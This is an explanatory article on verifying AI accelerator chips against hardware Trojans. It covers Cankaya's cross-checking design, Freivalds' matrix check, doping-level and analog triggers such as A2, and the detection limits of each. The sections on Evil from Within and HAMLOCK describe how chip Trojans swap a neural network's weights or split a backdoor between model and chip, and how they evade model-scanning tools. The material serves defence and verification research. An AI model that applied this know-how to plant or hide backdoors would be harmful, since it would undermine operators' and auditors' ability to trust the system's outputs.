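1. Optical splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of accelerators. A small device called a network tap calculates hashes of the copy and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data and a record of how the accelerators processed it.
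4. Three small computer clusters, sealed off inside the operator's data centre, repeat the calculation. The operator, the inspector and a third party each trust one of them. The clusters come from different supply chains and run different software.
5. The clusters compare their results and release a verdict only if they agree.

Both sides need to trust only the simple parts that direct the data. The simplest kind of splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

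Each side also needs a fast chip to repeat the work, and may not trust that chip either. Cankaya suggests pairing it with a small, slow computer that the side does trust. The small computer sends the fast chip the inputs but not the operator's answer, so the chip can't copy it. The small computer then compares the two answers itself.

Cankaya designed the system to reveal forbidden uses of AI, but it would also expose a Trojan that corrupts an answer if the inspector samples that answer. Like ByteDance's monitoring system, it checks the chips on their real work instead of on special test inputs. It could also catch tampering outside the accelerator, such as Eclypsium's attack on a model's weights, because recalculating the answer with the declared weights would give a different result.

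The design is still a working draft, which Cankaya published to invite corrections. An earlier project, SAFER PATH, divided programs among processors that might contain Trojans. According to Cankaya, the SAFER PATH prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it did not test the benefit of using processors from different suppliers.

### Getting different chips to agree

Rounding complicates these comparisons, as it does known-answer tests. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, rounding removes each 4 and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An accelerator may add thousands of numbers for each entry in a matrix product, and different chips and programs add them in different orders.

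Cankaya proposes recording everything that determines the order of the additions. This includes the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while a model is in use. A different processor can then reproduce those additions and match every bit of the result, if the operator avoids operations whose order varies unpredictably. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using a program not yet optimised for speed.

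Verde, another system that Cankaya describes, fixes the order of operations and uses 32-bit numbers. It produced identical results on several Nvidia GPUs, but that does not show that chips from unrelated suppliers would agree. An inspector could instead use statistics to decide which small differences are normal, and this would be more convenient for the operator.

### Freivalds' check

An auditor can check a matrix multiplication without repeating the whole calculation by using a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

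Suppose that a chip returns C as the product of A and B. The auditor picks a random vector r, a column of numbers that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. The auditor multiplies B by r, which gives a single column, and then multiplies A by that column, so there is no need to multiply two whole matrices.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns 23 instead of 22. If r is (1, 1), the first entry of A(Br) is 41 and the first entry of Cr is 42, so the auditor finds the error. If r is (1, 0), the second column of C is multiplied by zero, so both entries are 19 and the auditor misses the error. Two of the four possible vectors reveal it.

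The test never does worse than this on any wrong product. Let D = C − AB, and suppose that the entry of D in row i and column j is not zero. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including

D(i,1) × r1 + D(i,2) × r2 + … + D(i,n) × rn = 0

Whatever the other entries of r are, changing rj from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D(i,j), so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k rounds with new random vectors all miss it with probability at most 1/2^k.

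Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 8,192³, or about 550 billion, multiplications. One round of the check multiplies each of three matrices by a vector, which takes 3 × 8,192², or about 201 million. Ten rounds take about 2 billion, or 0.4% of the original work, and miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 1,024. Twenty rounds take 0.7% and reduce that limit to about one in a million.

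The auditor must choose r only after receiving C. A Trojan that had r in advance could put its errors in the columns of C that r multiplies by zero.

Moving the data can take longer than the arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, the three matrices occupy about 400 megabytes. An H100 at peak speed does the multiplication in about a millisecond, but its PCIe link, at roughly 64 gigabytes a second, needs about six milliseconds to send all three matrices to another computer. Checking every product this way would slow the accelerator considerably, so checking a sample is more practical.

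The limit of 1 in 1,024 also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even if the chip is clean, so the auditor has to allow some difference. Suppose the entries of C are around 1 and the chip rounds them to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, with a typical error of 0.002. Each entry of Cr is the sum of about 4,096 of these numbers. If their errors are independent, the sum has a typical error of 0.002 × √4,096, or about 0.13.

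Ten rounds involve 81,920 comparisons, so the auditor needs a high threshold to avoid frequent false alarms. At six standard deviations, or about 0.8, a clean chip would fail roughly once in 6,000 products. But a Trojan could change one entry by 0.5, half its value, and usually go undetected.

The auditor can reduce this problem by requesting C in 32-bit numbers, before the final rounding, or avoid it by using whole numbers. If A and B contain 8-bit whole numbers, each entry of C is at most about 134 million, which fits in 32 bits without rounding, so the limit of 1 in 1,024 holds. However, a whole-number test uses the chip's integer circuits, and the Trojan may be in the floating-point ones.

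Cankaya also hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will eventually replace the sealed clusters. Such a proof would let the operator show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). Running the same pass without a proof should take less than a second. These proofs also work with whole numbers, so reproducing an accelerator's rounding in them remains an open problem.

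### What matching answers can hide

A chip that gives correct answers while leaking data passes every comparison of outputs. Cankaya would therefore monitor the network links and use shielding, filters and radio jamming to block other routes out of the data centre. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a trillion-parameter model with eight bits per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

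The sealed clusters need even stricter protection, because the inspector's computers process the operator's secrets there and a leak of a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would block the verdict. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Redundancy therefore doesn't fully solve the problem with information barriers, because the operator still has to let untrusted electronics handle secret data.

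Cross-checking also can't prevent a chip from failing on command. A Trojan could shut down a whole fleet when a certain input arrived, even if every earlier comparison had matched. Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage if only one supplier's chips contained the Trojan.

A chip could also do its declared work correctly and use its spare capacity for something else. To make this harder, an inspector can fill the chip's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. If the chip has overwritten the data, it must fetch a copy from elsewhere. Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with roughly 0.1 microseconds for reading local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can tell one server's memory from another's. The method also assumes that the inspector knows how much memory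 the chip has, so a chip with hidden memory could pass.

Chips from different suppliers may also share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of three suppliers. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising all three. But if there is also a 5% chance that the attacker can compromise all three through a shared tool or factory, the overall chance rises to about 5%.

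Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and that TSMC dominates their manufacture. An Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU can therefore come from the same foundry. An attacker at that foundry would have to make both designs give the same wrong answer to the same input, which is harder than altering one design but might be feasible if the payload simply replaced the answer with zero. The inspector can reduce this risk by repeating the sampled work on chips from another foundry, which can be older because the check doesn't have to be fast.

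### The case for a chip that both sides trust

Some researchers still want hardware that both rivals could trust, partly because cross-checking finds a violation only after it has happened. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which would put each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls all the data going in and out. The second processor could block a forbidden calculation before it ran, and could encrypt outgoing data to make it harder for a Trojan in the accelerator to leak anything readable.

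The second processor's design would be public, and several parties would have to sign each firmware update. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect development to take several years and are unsure how secure the result would be.

As with Caliptra, a public design doesn't show that the foundry followed it. Petrie and colleagues think the parties could monitor the supply chain well enough, for example through random inspections, but they don't explain how in detail. This gap is serious because it leaves open the problem that led Cankaya to give up on mutually trusted chips.

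In a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues accept much of Cankaya's argument. They see no feasible way to verify a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and they know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. They think rivals could verify such a chip only by building it together, which designers and foundries would resist because it could expose their trade secrets.

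Yet Harack and colleagues also conclude that existing technology allows rival states to verify each other's hardware and code, though the states would have to rebuild much of their equipment and monitor it continuously. The two conclusions are compatible because the verified hardware doesn't have to include the accelerators. It could be a simpler chip that both sides can inspect or build together, placed at the boundary of an enclosure of untrusted chips.

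The disagreement with Cankaya is therefore mostly about the smaller chip that watches the accelerator. Cankaya wants each side to use its own, while Petrie, Harack and their colleagues think the two sides could share one. Whether sharing would work probably depends on how much the chip has to do. Cankaya acknowledges that arms-control researchers have had some success with extremely simple chips, and a chip that only calculates hashes might be simple enough to verify. FlexHEG needs a general-purpose processor that can enforce changing rules, which would be much harder to verify.

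Cankaya's approach also depends on trusted chips, since each side needs at least one small computer it trusts. Under Cankaya's own rule, each side would have to make that computer domestically. The United States and China could do so, but a private buyer or a country without a foundry would need either a chip simple enough to inspect or a supplier it was willing to trust.

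## How small and quiet a malicious change can be

Cankaya would not trust even an inspected chip, partly because an attacker can alter its transistors without adding any. If such a change escaped functional tests, side-channel measurements and imaging, no outside auditor could show that a chip was clean. Several research groups have designed Trojans they describe as nearly undetectable. They usually ran a few detection methods and argued that the others would fail, so it matters which ones they ran.

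### Changes to doping

Dopants are impurities in a chip's silicon. Some supply mobile electrons, which makes an area n-type, and others leave gaps that behave like positive charges, which makes it p-type. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014, idea first presented in 2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that using the wrong type of dopant in a few transistors can fix a logic gate's output at 1 or 0, whatever its input. The altered chip has no extra transistors, and its wiring matches the layout exactly.

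Becker (2013) describes a Trojan in a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys. The Trojan sets most of the hidden bits from which the generator calculates its output to constant values. The paper reports that the output still passed NIST's standard randomness tests when only 32 bits remained random. An attacker would then have 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible keys to try, which would take about four seconds at a billion guesses a second.

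The altered generator also passed the chip's built-in self-test. The test feeds the generator a fixed input and compares a checksum of the output with the expected value, but a wrong output can have the right checksum. *Keyed Logic BIST for Trojan Detection in SoC* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2014) proposes making the self-test depend on a key that the foundry doesn't know when it makes the chip. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* warns that a foundry can also tamper with circuits added to detect Trojans.

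An auditor could instead check the generator's output for repeated numbers. If the output depends on only 32 random bits, the first repeat should come after about 82,000 outputs on average, and a million outputs should contain more than a hundred matching pairs. A clean generator of 128-bit numbers would almost never repeat one. The attacker could leave 60 bits random, which would delay the first repeat to about 1.3 billion outputs, but trying every key would then take 36 years at a billion guesses a second. The Trojan passed the standard tests because they check for other kinds of pattern, but this simple additional test would catch the 32-bit version.

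Functional tests are less useful against the other Trojan that Becker and colleagues designed, because the circuit it alters still encrypts correctly. The Trojan weakens the circuit's protection against power analysis, so an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption can recover the key.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that doping changes can only alter existing circuits, which makes it hard for an attacker to build a sophisticated trigger. Without one, the payload is always active, so a functional test is more likely to expose it.

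### Seeing dopants with an electron microscope

Becker and colleagues thought a dedicated laboratory set-up might eventually identify dopants, but that doing so across millions of small transistors seemed impractical. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) tested whether dopants were visible at all. Their test chip, made at 180 nm, had cells that use the same kind of doping change legitimately, to hide a circuit's function from copiers. They polished the chip down to its contacts, where the metal wiring meets the silicon, and imaged it with an optical microscope, an electron microscope and an ion beam.

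The cells looked almost identical in the optical images, but their contacts differed in brightness in the electron-microscope images. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface, leaving it positively charged. If a contact is connected to a large conducting region, electrons flow in and replace the missing ones. Otherwise, the contact stays positive, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks darker. The doping determines how large the connected region is. Engineers who investigate failed chips call this effect passive voltage contrast.

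Of the four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon, one stood out at a magnification of 1,500, and all four looked different at 6,000 and above. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an AES encryption circuit with 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification. Quadrupling the magnification requires up to 16 times as many images, or up to 1,232 for this circuit. At the same number of gates per image, an H100 with room for 20 billion gates would need about 1.6 billion images, which would take 52 years at one image a second.

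The experiment disproves the claim that doping changes are invisible, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers knew how each cell was configured. It also used 180 nm technology, which is much older than that of any current accelerator. Failure analysts have since delayered 10 nm chips from the back to examine some of the doped regions using the same effect. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a system that mills and images a chip without exposing it to air, which contaminates the surface and spoils the contrast. These are tools for finding defects, and nobody seems to have used them in a blind search for a Trojan on a modern chip.

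An auditor could reasonably check a small, attractive target this way, such as the random number generator or the security module. This check would need separate samples, because the back-side method of Puschner and colleagues dissolves the silicon that contains the dopants.

### A2, an analog trigger on a real chip

Yang and colleagues made the opposite compromise with their Trojan, A2, which adds a little circuitry in exchange for a trigger that ordinary use is unlikely to set off. The trigger stores a little charge each time a particular wire switches. The charge leaks away if the wire switches only occasionally, but builds up if it switches many times quickly. Once enough charge has built up, the Trojan changes a stored bit that gives a program full control of the processor.

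The researchers had A2 manufactured inside an open-source processor, using 65 nm technology. The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres, about 0.0006% of the area. A digital circuit that did the same job took 91 cells and about 30 times as much space. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary programs run at the same temperatures never triggered it.

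Those five programs came from a suite for measuring the performance of embedded processors, so they don't show whether a test designed to find A2 would succeed. On average, the trigger took 7 to 14 rapid switches to activate, depending on its design and the switching speed. A tester who made every normally quiet wire switch a few dozen times in a row might well set it off, if the chip allowed this direct control. The tester would also have to check the privilege bit, since most harmless programs run the same whether or not they have full control. The researchers also built a version that combines two triggers, which would be harder to set off by accident.

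A2's effect on power consumption is tiny. The whole chip drew 6.2 milliwatts on standby and up to 23.7 milliwatts when running a program, with fluctuations of up to 3 microwatts. The equipment couldn't measure the trigger's power separately, so Yang and colleagues simulated it. The two versions of the trigger drew about 0.005 and 0.5 microwatts at the fastest switching rate their attack program could achieve. The differences between clean chips would hide either amount.

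The simulation predicted the number of switches needed to within about 15%. For one version, though, it overestimated how long the trigger stays active by a factor of four, because the software modelled the leakage poorly.

A2 also slows the wire it taps by about 1.2 picoseconds in simulation. That is 0.03% of the processor's 4-nanosecond clock period (the paper gives 0.33%, apparently by mistake), but about 6% of the wire's delay. To measure the slowdown, an auditor would need to know which wire to test and have an instrument that resolves a picosecond, with about 20 times finer resolution than the one Mukherjee and colleagues describe.

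Yang and colleagues argue that imaging wouldn't find A2 either, because the added gate looks almost identical to the others. That would be true without a reference to compare the images with. But Yang and colleagues assume that the foundry received an honest layout, in which A2's location is empty. Puschner and colleagues found every working cell that had replaced filler in their four chips, one of which used 65 nm technology. Comparing images of the chip with the layout should therefore expose A2, although nobody appears to have tried it on an A2 chip.

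### Later defences against A2

*On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) presents R2D2, a monitor designed to detect analog triggers. It counts how often certain normally quiet signals switch within a fixed period, and interrupts the processor if a count reaches a threshold. The researchers had a 130 nm processor manufactured with both R2D2 and an A2-type Trojan, and report that R2D2 detected the attack.

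Suppose that a Trojan needs n switches and the monitor's threshold is A. The switches may straddle two counting periods, so the monitor can miss some attacks. By the researchers' formula, the detection rate is

0 if n ≤ A, n/A − 1 if n is between A and 2A, and 1 if n ≥ 2A

The most sensitive version of A2 needed about 7.4 switches of a signal on average to trigger. A monitor with a threshold of 3 switches would always catch it, while a threshold of 5 would catch it about 48% of the time. A low threshold is practical only for signals that rarely switch in normal use, and an attacker can choose a signal that the monitor doesn't watch.

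*T-TER* (2019) instead tries to prevent the attack by laying out wires so that tampering leaves evidence. *High-Precision Nano-Amp Current Sensor and Obfuscation based Analog Trojan Detection Circuit* proposes a sensor that recognises analog Trojans by the current they draw, both in factory tests and in normal operation. Designers have to include these defences before manufacture, so they don't help someone checking an existing accelerator that lacks them.

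### A Trojan that swaps a model's weights

A Trojan in a neural-network chip can produce a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) added a Trojan to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran it on an FPGA. The Trojan replaces a few of the model's weights as they enter the accelerator. The copy in the computer's memory stays intact, so its hash would match the original.

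The attack targeted VGG-16, an image-recognition network, trained on German traffic signs. Replacing 30 weights, about 0.07% of those in the network's final layer, made the system misread 78% of stop signs as right-of-way signs when the image contained a special patch covering 6.25% of its area. Replacing more weights raised this rate to at most 83%. Accuracy on ordinary images remained about 94%, the same as for the unaltered model in the accelerator's number format.

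According to Warnecke and colleagues, the Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles. The size increase would probably be larger in a manufactured chip, because an attacker must be able to load the replacement weights after the chip is in use. The researchers loaded them by reprogramming the FPGA, so the Trojan didn't include a loading mechanism.

They measured the circuit's size and speed but didn't try to detect the Trojan with side-channel measurements or imaging. They argue that an auditor can't compare the chip with a clean one, because the designer or a supplier inserted the Trojan, and that reverse-engineering the circuit isn't feasible in practice. If the foundry inserted it instead, an auditor could compare the chip with the designer's layout. They also argue that tools for finding backdoors in models must fail, because the model outside the chip is unchanged.

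A functional test can't find a wrong answer until someone loads the replacement weights. After that, the Trojan may be easier to detect than one would expect from its success rate. It swaps the weights every time the target model runs, even if the image contains no patch. The sign with the highest score usually stays the same, but the scores should often change slightly. An auditor could notice the difference with ordinary images by running the model on the chip and in software and comparing the exact scores. Warnecke and colleagues accept that such a comparison can reveal discrepancies, but point out that it wouldn't identify the patch. An auditor doesn't need to identify the patch if the only decision is whether to reject the chip.

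### HAMLOCK, which divides a backdoor between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack split between the model and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of one to three neurons so that they output unusually high values when an image contains a certain patch of 3 by 3 pixels. On its own, the model still identifies the image correctly, but a circuit in the chip detects the high values and raises the score of a wrong answer.

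The researchers tested three networks (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on four standard image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet). With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded on every image that contained the patch, and with three, on 93% to 100% of them. The changes to the model reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by at most 2.8 percentage points. Activating the hardware Trojan didn't reduce it further, so ordinary test images rarely, if ever, set off the attack.

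They then ran a range of tools for finding backdoors in models:

- **Scans of the model.** Neural Cleanse and MNTD never flagged the altered models. They also missed DFBA, a conventional backdoor that the researchers used for comparison.
- **Checks of individual images.** IBD-PSC and TED did no better than chance on HAMLOCK, although they caught between 81% and 100% of the images with DFBA's patch.
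- **Checks of inputs and outputs only.** STRIP and BBCaL performed close to chance even with the hardware Trojan active, but they did little better on DFBA.
- **Retraining and pruning.** The attack still worked on at least 89.5% of images with the patch after attempts to remove it.

The result for IBD-PSC and TED is the most informative, because it shows that tools able to catch a conventional backdoor can miss this one. Both tools were run on the model without the altered chip, though, where the model gives the right answer even with the patch, so there was no misbehaviour to find. The result is a good reason not to rely on scanning the model alone, but weak evidence about whether an auditor could find the circuit.

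Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware tests. They considered functional tests and side-channel analysis but judged them impractical, because a network has too many possible inputs and the circuit is too small. One of the researchers, Swarup Bhunia, also helped develop MERO, the method for generating tests for rare triggers. He says in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that an effective defence is possible if it combines checking the manufactured silicon for even tiny changes with monitoring the model's behaviour while it runs.

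### Whether a small overhead makes a Trojan undetectable

The argument that HAMLOCK would escape side-channel analysis is based on its small size. The researchers used design software to estimate each accelerator's area and power for a 45 nm process, but did not have a chip made.

| Accelerator | Original area | Area added, three neurons | Original power | Power added, one neuron | Power added, three neurons |
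|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.095 mm² | 0.1% | 0.70 mW | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| LeNet | 0.158 mm² | 0.06% | 51.6 mW | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 mm² | 0.004% | 186.7 mW | 0.004% | 0.01% |

The three-neuron circuit adds 24 microwatts in every row. The percentages vary because the accelerators draw different amounts of power. The abstract emphasises overheads "as low as 0.01%", but the circuit increases the VGG-16 accelerator's power by over 3%.

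A 3.4% increase may be detectable from total power alone. If the power of clean chips has a standard deviation of 3%, the increase is only 1.1 standard deviations, and a threshold of three standard deviations would catch only about 3% of tampered chips. But if an auditor had 100 suspect chips, all with the Trojan, and 100 clean ones from comparable production runs, the difference between the two averages would be eight times its expected random variation. This test would be fairly cheap for a maker of small devices.

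Such a change is much harder to detect on a data-centre GPU. On a 700-watt H100, 24 microwatts is about one part in 30 million, too little to detect in total power with any realistic number of chips. A GPU's user also can't isolate a region small enough to make the difference stand out. For total power, the researchers' conclusion therefore applies more strongly to GPUs than to the accelerators they studied, although they explicitly exclude GPUs from their scope.

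The other methods can still detect a Trojan with a small overhead. HAMLOCK's larger circuit covers about 100 square micrometres, enough for perhaps 50 simple gates at 45 nm. An auditor who has a trusted layout and can image the right area would easily see a change of that size. Repeating the computation on a clean chip with the same weights would also expose HAMLOCK whenever an image triggered it.

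### Chips made before the model exists

The attacker in HAMLOCK must know the model's structure and all its weights, and be able to change some of the weights. HAMLOCK also assumes the attacker has a small set of clean images for adjusting the attack. It used 100 images, though five were enough for a 70% success rate in one test. These assumptions fit cases where a company sends its finished model to a contractor and gets back a chip built to run it.

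A foundry that makes GPUs, by contrast, may produce an H100 before the models that will run on it exist, and the owner will probably run many models on it over several years. Warnecke and colleagues address this by loading the replacement weights later, but their attacker must then obtain the model and gain access to the installed chip. Amgain and colleagues suggest putting the monitoring circuits in a few of a general-purpose chip's arithmetic units. The vendor's compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the chip, would then send the altered neurons to those units. They have not shown that this works, because each accelerator in their experiments was designed for one fixed network.

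A GPU schedules its work differently from run to run, so the altered neurons' calculations might not run on a unit with a monitor. An attacker could put a monitor in every arithmetic unit, but unrelated calculations with large numbers might then trigger them. A developer that trains its own model can also compare the weights it deploys with the ones it trained, which would reveal HAMLOCK's changes unless the attacker had altered both copies. Bhunia expects the method to also work for language models on FPGAs and custom chips, and told Help Net Security that his group is working on this.

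An attacker has to know the model to force a particular wrong answer. But a foundry could build a Trojan that leaks whatever data passes through the chip, or one that stops the chip when a certain value arrives, without knowing anything about future models. The difficulty of adapting HAMLOCK to GPUs is therefore only partly reassuring.

In the table below, "demonstrated" means researchers tried the method on the Trojan or a close equivalent, including in simulation. "Argued" means the conclusion rests on reasoning, and "untested" means no experiment by the researchers or their critics has settled the matter. The imaging results assume a trusted layout.

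| Trojan | Functional tests | Side-channel analysis | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added digital circuit with a rare trigger | Demonstrated: targeted tests find many narrow triggers in small circuits | Demonstrated: finds some in small circuits | Demonstrated: finds most altered cells in small chips |
| Doping change in a random number generator | Demonstrated: passes the self-test and standard randomness tests. A search for repeats is untested | Argued: too small to find | Demonstrated: doping is visible on a 180 nm chip with legitimate cells |
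| A2 | Demonstrated: five ordinary programs don't set it off. Targeted tests are untested | Argued: too small to find, based on simulated power and delay | Untested: its designers expect a miss, but results with other added cells suggest detection |
| Weight-swapping Trojan | Argued: exact comparison with software finds it once the attacker has loaded the weights | Argued: too small to find | Argued: possible in principle but too costly |
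| HAMLOCK | Argued: too many possible inputs to find the trigger | Argued: too small to find, based on estimated power and area | Untested |

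## What to compare a chip with when its designer is not trusted

Comparing images of a chip with its layout should expose A2 and might expose HAMLOCK, but only if the layout doesn't contain the Trojan. A Trojan planted by the designer will be in the layout, so the images will match. It will also be in every chip, so an auditor who averages thousands of chips, sorts them into groups or compares neighbouring multiprocessors will find no difference. Most research on hardware Trojans considers an attack by the foundry or by an outside vendor that supplied part of the design. Most of the resulting methods need a clean chip, access to the design or circuits added before manufacture, and a buyer who distrusts the chip's designer may have none of these. Detection rates that depend on a clean chip or a layout without the Trojan therefore don't apply here.

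Some references don't depend on the designer. Freivalds' check uses only arithmetic to verify a matrix product, so it works no matter who designed the chip. COVERT, which Hasan and colleagues developed for ordinary processors, assumes that neither the designer nor the foundry is trustworthy and takes its list of rare events from other, open designs. Designers can also hide memory in a chip, as bunniestudios points out, so an auditor can count the memory blocks in an infrared image and compare the total with the declared amount. But the first two methods can only find a Trojan that activates during the test, and the infrared image only reveals one that is large enough to see.

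### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on the chips it could sell to China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and asked it to explain them and submit supporting material. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported AI chips, and a claim it attributed to American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. These reasons concern what a chip could contain and are not evidence about the H20 itself.

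Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that GPUs should never have secret access or kill switches, because attackers would eventually exploit them. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to avoid backdoors, since the discovery of one would damage its sales everywhere, but that incentive doesn't give an auditor anything to compare a chip with.

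Neither side appears to have published a measurement, a circuit or a layout, and no laboratory is publicly known to have examined an H20 for a Trojan. Nvidia's case was harder to prove than the regulator's. Demonstrating one working backdoor would have proved the regulator right, but no single test could have proved Nvidia right, because a chip that passes may still contain a trigger that the test missed. Chinese companies already owned many H20s, so the regulator had plenty of chips to open. Without a trusted design, though, its engineers would have had to interpret billions of gates with nothing to compare them with.

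No public technical evidence has settled the dispute, and attention has moved to other chips. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. According to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), Nvidia was still selling only small numbers there in November 2026, and the Chinese government had been slow to approve purchases. The slow approvals are weak evidence of a security problem, because China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

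H200 chips sold to China are assembled in Taiwan but must travel through the United States on the way, so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. A Chinese auditor who suspects American agencies would therefore have to consider tampering in transit as well as in the design.

### The Chip Security Act and disclosed tracking

The tracking proposals that worried the Chinese regulator include the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The original bill would give the US Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification, through software, firmware or hardware, on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The bill appears not to have become law by early December 2026, although Nvidia already offers location checks through its Fleet Intelligence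 software.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a location check that also relies on network delays. It can reveal a chip's general location without revealing the exact site. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's private key can make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

The buyer's auditor can test a disclosed feature of this kind by recording what the chip sends, finding out who can request its location, and checking whether the chip keeps working when the network blocks its replies. The buyer may still refuse the chip because of the results, but that is a policy decision. A hidden backdoor is harder to test for because the auditor doesn't know whether it exists, where it is on the chip, or what would activate it.

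A disclosed feature could also hide an undisclosed one. A tracking circuit may accept messages from outside, hold a secret key and sign replies. A remote shutdown needs much of the same hardware, so a designer could add it with one undocumented command and very little extra circuitry. The auditor would therefore have to find every command the circuit accepts, including undocumented ones.

Reber distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. The distinction is sound but less reassuring if a government or supplier makes the software a condition of sale, because the owner can still inspect it but can no longer refuse it.

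A US official examining the same chip would have the opposite concern, that the tracking feature might be missing or disabled by the owner. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to track chips without changing the accelerator's circuits. A second processor could sit beside the accelerator and report its location, or inspectors could visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. The buyer's auditor could test the second processor on its own, which is easier than testing a block inside a large die. Inspections and cameras would remove the need for a tracking circuit, but the owner would have to let the inspectors in.

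### From a disclosed design to a finished chip

To clear a chip whose designer is not trusted, an auditor needs the designer to disclose the design. The auditor must then check that the design contains nothing malicious and that the silicon matches it. Both checks are necessary because the designer could publish a clean design and send the foundry a different one, or the chip could match a layout that contains a Trojan.

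The design exists as source code, a netlist and a layout. An auditor would start with the source code, because it is the easiest form to read, and would then have to confirm that the netlist and layout implement it.

Chip companies already use equivalence checkers to compare the code with the netlist. For an output that the two versions calculate as F(x) and G(x) from the same inputs x, the checker builds a combined circuit

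M(x) = F(x) ⊕ G(x)

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree. A solver then searches for an input that makes M equal to 1. If it proves that there is none, the two versions agree on every possible input.

Suppose the code is clean but the netlist contains a Trojan that flips an output when 128 input bits match a secret value. Random tests could not find that value, even if they ran on a whole fleet of chips. The solver can often work it out from the gates, because the circuit that recognises the value has to contain it. A rare trigger therefore gives an attacker much less protection against someone who has the design.

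If the circuit has memory, equivalence checking usually requires a mapping between the flip-flops in the two versions. It also only compares versions of a design, so it can't detect a Trojan that was already in the original source code. To find one, the auditor needs an independent statement of what the chip should do. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) notes that formal verification can replace a clean reference only if the specification covers all the behaviour the circuit is allowed to have, which is true only of restricted types of design. The AES encryption standard, for example, defines the correct output for every input, but no public document describes an H100's scheduler as completely.

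The last step is to compare the design with the silicon, which for a modern chip means delayering and imaging a sample. Matching the images directly to the design code remains the open problem Baker and colleagues identified, but a disclosed layout file would let the auditor split the comparison in two. Software would check the layout file against the code, using exact shapes without the dust and blur of microscope images. The auditor would then use the microscope only to confirm that the chip has the shapes in the file, as Puschner and colleagues did with their four small chips.

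Baker and colleagues, writing about an AI treaty, describe untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for any scheme that relies on security features inside accelerators. They suggest developing open-source designs for those features and having experts examine them closely before leading chipmakers adopt them. The features include secure boot, which checks firmware before running it, and protection against physical tampering. The designer could keep the rest of the accelerator secret, but the auditor would then know little about what that part could do. Existing chips that proved insecure might also have to be replaced.

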